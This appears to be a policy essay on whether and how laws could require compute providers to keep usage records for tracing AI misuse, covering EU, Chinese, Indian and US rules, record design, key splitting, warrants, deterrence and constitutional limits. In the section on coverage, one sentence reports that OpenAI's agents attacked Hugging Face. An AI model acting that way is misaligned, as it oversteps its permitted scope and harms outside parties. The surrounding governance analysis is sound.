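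These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, could pose large-scale risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. A company with 757 H100s, just below the American licence threshold, would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

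The developer's technical documentation must include the compute used for training, but the Act does not require a metered log of the run. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate this figure from either their chip use or the model's design. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer could therefore work out that it had to notify the Commission without checking any machine's records. The cloud provider that rented out the chips has no matching duty to report the run, so the Commission does not automatically get a second figure to compare with the developer's.

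### Logs and real names in China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 with amendments effective from January 2026, requires network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Providers of several services, including internet access, must also check users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who does not provide theirs. Operators must give technical support to the police and state security bodies when they investigate crimes or protect national security.

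A newer rule, in force since September 2025, requires services that generate content with AI to label it. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the service may provide it, but must log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs to trace a fake video to an account. Like the network logs, they would not show how much compute anyone had used.

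### Bills in Congress and a veto in California

The most relevant bill in the US Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access to chips. BIS supported it, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. WilmerHale reports that the bill has not become law, and doubts whether BIS already has the power to impose every part of its November rule. The bill would help settle that question, but it does not specify a format for usage records.

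Another bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns hardware design. Introduced in May 2025, it would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. This could show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not who was using it over the internet. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

California's legislature came closer to a tracing law in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill applied to operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about the business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to record the internet address and time of each access, and keep records of its checks for seven years for the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin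 Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California's later law, SB 53, places duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but omits these requirements for cluster operators.

SB 1047 would also have required operators to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run such models. An operator could have met this requirement through the scheduler or hypervisor without redesigning the kernel.

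### How close the laws come to an operating-system design

None of these laws mandates an operating-system design. India's directions affect ordinary machines the most, because they require logs and accurate clocks, but they let companies decide how to design the logging system. The EU does impose a design requirement, but it applies to the AI system, not the kernel it runs on. The American rule requires suppliers and data centres to know who their customers are and how much capacity they provide, which they can do with business records.

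The Orange Book of 1985 was much more specific, listing the fields for each audit entry. But it set a standard for systems that the US Defense Department used, and did not apply to every company that rented out computers.

Existing laws also do little about a provider that falsifies its own records. They do not require hash chains, independent witnesses or attestation of the software that makes the records. A provider could probably comply with all these laws on unmodified Linux machines with process accounting turned off, as long as it kept its customer files, rental records and some ordinary logs.

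## What a tracing law would have to specify

A law that required full usage records would have to define which machines it covers. If it covered every computer, including phones and office laptops, most of the records would be of everyday activity such as reading email. A threshold based on capacity avoids this. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 101,000 H100s, over 130 times as many as the November 2026 export rule lets a foreign data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

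The lower threshold seems better for tracing, because the higher one would exclude most of the providers whose customers might need to be traced. The law should also cover companies that use their own machines. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to avoid regulation by classifying its use as internal, and OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure when they attacked Hugging Face.

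Rules on AI usually select which workloads to cover by the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European, American and British approaches attaches any duty to running a finished model. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it makes repeated attempts at each answer. Since people mostly misuse models by running them, a tracing law should count all chip-hours, including those used to run models.

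### Fields and retention

A minimum record has to link a person, a workload and an amount of compute, and make missing entries noticeable.

| Field | Do providers already collect it? | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, its owners and a named responsible person | Mostly | The customer uses false papers or a shell company |
| Account and credential that started the workload | Yes | A thief uses someone else's credential |
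| Chips assigned, with start and end times | Yes, for billing | The provider leaves out a job |
| Chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Usually | The customer alters the workload, or the provider alters the figures |
| Sequence number and a hash of the previous record | Not as a rule | The provider keeps two logs |

Heim and colleagues considered it very difficult or impossible for customers to change billing data. A dishonest provider, however, could falsify most of what the table lists, so the last row matters as much as the others.

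A log of program starts would be more intrusive. The law could require one only where the provider already controls the kernel, as at a supercomputing centre, and let the provider withhold the log unless an investigator obtained a warrant.

Telecommunications offers some evidence on how long to keep records. In 2011 the European Commission evaluated the EU's Data Retention Directive, which made phone and internet companies store data about their customers' communications. It reported that about 90 percent of the data that authorities obtained was at most six months old when they requested it. Compute records may need to be kept longer. If reports were filed twice a year, a six-month log could start to expire before an auditor knew about a run. Keeping detailed events for a year, and customer files and totals for several years, would leave time to investigate.

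### Records, keys and warrants

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify compute use, why anyone should trust the verifiers, and how they would keep the information secure. A single government database would help investigators, but it would also make it easier for a thief to steal the records or for a government to watch its critics. It would be safer to leave the records with each provider and send only hourly root hashes to an independent witness.

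The provider could also encrypt old records under a key that nobody holds alone. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the value of a line at x = 0. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The provider receives 10 (the value at x = 1), a court receives 13 (x = 2), and an independent body receives 16 (x = 3). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone cannot, because a line through a single point could run in any direction. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic with remainders. Splitting the key protects the archive only if the provider deletes the unencrypted copies.

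The law would have to state what triggers disclosure. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most information to themselves until a warrant or another existing legal power requires disclosure, and report automatically only in cases such as very large training runs. A tracing law could let a regulator receive totals above the threshold routinely, a customer's name after a documented incident, and credentials or program logs only with a warrant. Investigators would also need a quick way to order a provider to preserve records while a judge considers the request.

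An American case about hotels shows why the judge matters. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement because a hotel owner who refused could be punished before a neutral decision-maker had heard the objection. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the registers.

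### Providers or operating-system makers

A law that placed the duty on operating-system makers would have to specify who makes Linux, which runs most large computing clusters. That is hard, because thousands of people contribute to the kernel, companies such as Red Hat package it, and large cloud companies build their own versions. Linux's licence also allows anyone to change the code, so an owner could delete the recording functions and recompile the kernel within hours.

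To prevent this, the law would have to require hardware that runs only approved kernels. That would shift much of the duty to hardware makers and take control of the machine away from every owner, including universities that modify kernels for research. The requirement might be tolerable if it applied only to large AI clusters, but then it would in practice regulate those clusters' operators.

Legislators sometimes regulate operating systems directly. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age band to apps. A feature like that can work reasonably well if most people leave it on, but a usage log has to record even the few people who would try to turn it off.

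The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a US law from 1994, divides the work more usefully. It requires telephone companies to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, and their equipment suppliers to provide the necessary features at a reasonable charge. It does not let the police dictate a design, and it does not make a company decrypt what a customer encrypted unless the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. A tracing law could likewise hold the operator of the machines responsible for the record and leave the choice of kernel open, so that volunteers who publish Linux code would have no duty under it.

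### Four roles for providers

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Several of these mechanisms correspond to the four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Heim and colleagues' assessment, 2024 | Ansari's rating of related mechanisms, April 2026 |
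|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts | No direct equivalent |
| Record keeping | Keep information about customers and their use | Highly feasible | Billing and technical records: currently deployable |
| Verifying | Check identity, type of workload and amount of compute | Likely feasible for large workloads, but not for details of code or data | Identity checks: near-term. Classifying workloads: currently deployable if customers cooperate |
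| Enforcing | Restrict or cut off a customer | Highly feasible for accounts, but not yet for particular models | Cutting off access: currently deployable. Off-switches in chips: require research and development |

Billing records got the top rating, "currently deployable", even though each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a method can get that rating without being complete. Identity checks are easy for one provider to carry out alone, but they got a lower rating because providers would have to coordinate them.

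Meters built into chips are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in January 2027, a law could not depend on them until between mid-2032 and early 2035. A law passed before then should start with allocation records, electricity readings and inspections.

Providers would also need supervision. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, and perhaps licences like those for operators of other critical infrastructure. They worry most about providers that own an AI developer or have a close partnership with one, because the provider and the developer would both gain from a false report. An inspector should visit those providers more often and compare their records with outside evidence, such as chip sales.

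### Certification and missing records

Certifying an entire operating system would be slow. Linux developers release a new version about every nine or ten weeks and publish security fixes in between, so if an evaluation took six months, certified machines would be running software with known flaws. Certifying only the recorder and testing its results would be more practical. For example, a standard could allow an error of up to 1 percent in recorded processor time and no unrecorded program starts under a specified load.

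The penalty for missing records has to be high enough that destroying evidence doesn't pay. If the fine is $10 million for running a forbidden workload but only $100,000 for a missing log, a guilty provider will destroy the log. American financial regulators have imposed large fines for missing records without proving what the records would have shown. In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined a JPMorgan subsidiary $125 million for not preserving staff messages sent on personal devices.

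Crashes also cause logs to go missing. A fair rule would let the provider report an outage promptly and support its account with electricity readings. If the provider could not do so, the regulator could presume that the machines had been working at full capacity. A six-hour gap on 1,000 H100s would be 6,000 chip-hours, or at most about 2 × 10²² operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Capping the presumption at that amount would stop the regulator from treating a brief crash as evidence of a huge training run.

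### The chance of a penalty

Supporters of tracing expect it to deter misuse as well as help investigators. In the simplest model of deterrence, the expected penalty is the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. Suppose the system records 95 percent of misuse, investigators could attribute 70 percent of the recorded cases to the right person, somebody notices 20 percent of those, and 50 percent of the noticed cases end in a sanction:

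0.95 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0665, or about 6.7 percent

A $10 million fine would then have an expected cost of $665,000. The percentages are invented, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

| Change | Chance of a sanction |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.7% |
| Record all misuse instead of 95% | 7.0% |
| Attribute 90% correctly instead of 70% | 8.6% |
| Sanction 75% of noticed cases instead of 50% | 10.0% |
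| Notice 40% instead of 20% | 13.3% |

In this example, perfect recording barely raises the chance of a sanction, while noticing twice as many cases doubles it. A legislature that paid for logs but not investigators would be spending money on the wrong step.

The law's effect is also smaller than the total, because providers already record some misuse. If they recorded 60 percent of it without a mandate, the chance of a sanction would already be 4.2 percent, and the mandate would add only about 2.5 percentage points.

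If misuse has a 6.7 percent chance of being sanctioned, the penalty must exceed about 15 times the gain to outweigh it on average. The bitcoin researcher obtained at most $10,000, so the penalty would have had to exceed about $150,000, roughly the value of the computer time he used. Someone who took the same independent risk every month would have about a 56 percent chance of at least one sanction in a year (1 − 0.9335¹²).

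This model applies only if people know the odds of a penalty, care about them and can pay. A foreign intelligence service might expect no penalty, and a bankrupt start-up could not pay one. Penalizing innocent customers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If they had a 1 percent chance of the same $10 million fine, obeying the law would have an expected cost of $100,000, and the extra expected cost of breaking it would fall from $665,000 to $565,000.

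### Evidence from comparable duties

No country has tried a full compute-tracing law, so the evidence has to come from other record-keeping duties, the closest of which is telecommunications data retention. Germany required companies to store communications data for six months from 2008, until its Constitutional Court struck down the law in March 2010. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law then studied the effects for the justice ministry. Its researchers examined the share of crimes police solved from 1987 to 2010, compared Germany with Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years, and interviewed police and prosecutors.

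The researchers found no clear fall in the share of crimes solved after the German law ended, and no systematically higher share in Switzerland. But the investigators they interviewed described cases that had failed for lack of data. Both findings could be true, because national crime figures are too coarse to reveal an effect on a small number of cases. The study mainly measured how many crimes police solved, which is weak evidence of how many people the law deterred.

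Automatic records appear to have changed how American lorry drivers behave. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic device that records their driving hours, instead of paper logs that they could easily falsify. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared small haulage firms, which mostly had to install the devices, with large firms that already used them. Small firms' drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often afterwards. Inspectors check these records at the roadside, so violations are much more likely to be noticed than in a log nobody reads. Accidents did not fall, however, and speeding increased, probably because drivers were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours. A limit on recorded chip-hours could similarly push customers towards machines or methods that it does not cover.

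Denmark's DNA register is a less similar case, but the evidence for deterrence is stronger. In 2005 the country greatly expanded the group of suspects whose DNA police could store. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) compared people charged shortly before and after the change. Registration reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42 percent. The people in the study knew the police had their DNA, and a match identifies a person far more reliably than a login does.

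Maimon and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with intruders on computers set up to be attacked, some of which displayed a warning after a break-in. In the larger experiment, with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions, the warning shortened intrusions but did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately.

Identity checks are a weak point in this kind of system. Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted anonymous ones. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Mentioning the international rules did not make the firms more careful, and offering extra money made them less careful. An estimate that 70 percent of cases would be traced to the right person may therefore be optimistic when customers use shell companies.

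Records seem to deter people who expect somebody to check and who know that the record will identify them. A compute log does not automatically meet either condition. It would probably deter an employee tempted to mine cryptocurrency more than a well-funded group using stolen credentials.

### Limits in the US Constitution

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examined whether such a law would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the First, which protects speech. The answer depends mainly on the kind of information the law requires.

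Usage totals probably have no legal protection as private information. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that people had no protected privacy in the telephone numbers they dialled, because they gave them to the phone company, which recorded them for business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way. Encrypted data is different because the customer has deliberately kept the provider from reading it. More recent decisions about mobile phones also suggest that the Supreme Court is reluctant to apply old rules automatically to large amounts of digital data. But Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled whether encrypted data is protected, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not by itself create a right to privacy.

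The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those acting for it, so it matters whether a tracing law requires providers to search or only to report. US law requires online companies to report child abuse images they find, and several appeals courts have held that this duty does not turn a company's voluntary scanning into a government search. A law that ordered providers to inspect customers' training data would be much harder to defend. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed, so investigators might also need a warrant to act on a workload classifier's flag.

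Lu thinks the First Amendment would probably let the government require routine facts such as a name, a time and a quantity of compute. Requiring the provider to decide whether a model could be used for malicious purposes would be riskier, because that calls for a judgement. Lu's most ambitious argument is that forcing a provider to write decryption software would compel it to speak, because its encryption expresses a commitment to privacy. This argument seems weaker than the Fourth Amendment one. Many courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function. The best-known test of the issue, Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, ended before a court resolved the question.

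These limits would not prevent a law based on accounts, chips, times and totals, but Lu recognises that the information easiest to collect lawfully may reveal little about the actual danger.

### European rulings on data retention

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled several times on laws that make companies store data in case the police need it later. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down the Data Retention Directive, which had required storage for six months to two years. The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court ruled that member states also could not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime.

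Later rulings distinguish more carefully between types of data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security. It also allowed states to require companies to store customers' identities and, to fight serious crime, to store the internet addresses behind connections for a limited period. In 2024 it allowed authorities to use stored internet addresses to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement, provided that companies kept different kinds of data strictly separate so that nobody could build a detailed picture of a person's private life.

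These cases concern communications, and a court might treat a company's rental of 1,000 GPUs differently. But their reasoning suggests that a register of large customers would be much easier to defend in Europe than a log of every program everyone runs. Storing identities, usage totals and program logs separately would also make a tracing law easier to defend.

### Objections to controls on computing

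Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects governing AI through compute. According to Ansari's April paper, he regards AI compute as just distributed computing, so controlling it as a general capability would mean controlling the whole computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

Mueller's objection is persuasive against any law that claims to trace all misuse, since a fraudster can run a small model on a laptop. It is weaker against a law limited to large clusters of AI chips. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones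 and computers. Large clusters are therefore still distinctive enough to regulate separately, though they may become less so as training methods improve.

The essay defends Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement to track AI chips, against the charge that it would create a surveillance state. It compares the proposed rules with those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. By its rough estimate, the annoyance of regulation for chip companies would rise from about average to about the 95th percentile of American industries, and chip prices would rise by a few percent. The comparison works for a register of chips and data centres, but it doesn't address concerns about detailed logs of what customers run, which would reveal far more than a chip's location.

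Those logs could leak. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers, mostly from a six-month period in 2022. A competitor could learn from compute records when a company was training a new model and how much it was spending. A government could use them to find out which newspapers or opposition groups were analysing leaked documents. Encryption and short retention would reduce the damage, but providers can fully prevent a leak only by not recording the data.

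Compliance would probably cost small providers a larger share of their revenue. Suppose it takes three employees at $200,000 a year each, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A provider with 1,000 chips rented out all year would spend 3.4 percent of its revenue on those employees, while one with 100,000 chips would spend 0.03 percent on the same three. The larger provider would need more staff, but probably not 100 times as many.

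Customers could also move to another country, as several VPN companies did when India introduced its logging rules. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and consider making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Other governments may distrust the motive for such a proposal. Bernabei and colleagues report that a French commission accused Biden's AI order of reinforcing American dominance. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took effect 11 years after the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material.

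### The case for a narrow law

Many of these objections weaken if the law covers only large groups of AI chips, leaves detailed records with providers, and requires a warrant to open them. The main technical difficulty is then checking customers who use several providers without showing the regulator every job. Cryptographic commitments could help. A provider can commit to an amount *m* by publishing:

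C = gᵐhʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical system, and *r* is a secret random number that hides *m*. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their amounts:

(gᵐ¹hʳ¹) × (gᵐ²hʳ²) = gᵐ¹⁺ᵐ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

If a customer used 300,000 chip-hours with one provider and 250,000 with another, the regulator could multiply the two commitments to get a commitment to the total, without seeing either figure. The customer could then prove that the hidden total, 550,000, was below a limit of a million. Cryptographers already have efficient proofs of this kind, but nobody appears to use them for compute records. The proofs would not show whether a provider had committed to a false amount, so inspectors would still have to compare some of the amounts with meters and bills.

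Warrants can also delay an investigator by a day while an attack continues. An order to preserve the records would reduce the harm from that delay, and the provider could suspend the account under its own terms in the meantime. *Beyond Training* rated none of its 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs AI models itself. A narrow law would therefore be most useful against customers who rent large amounts of compute from providers willing to keep honest records.
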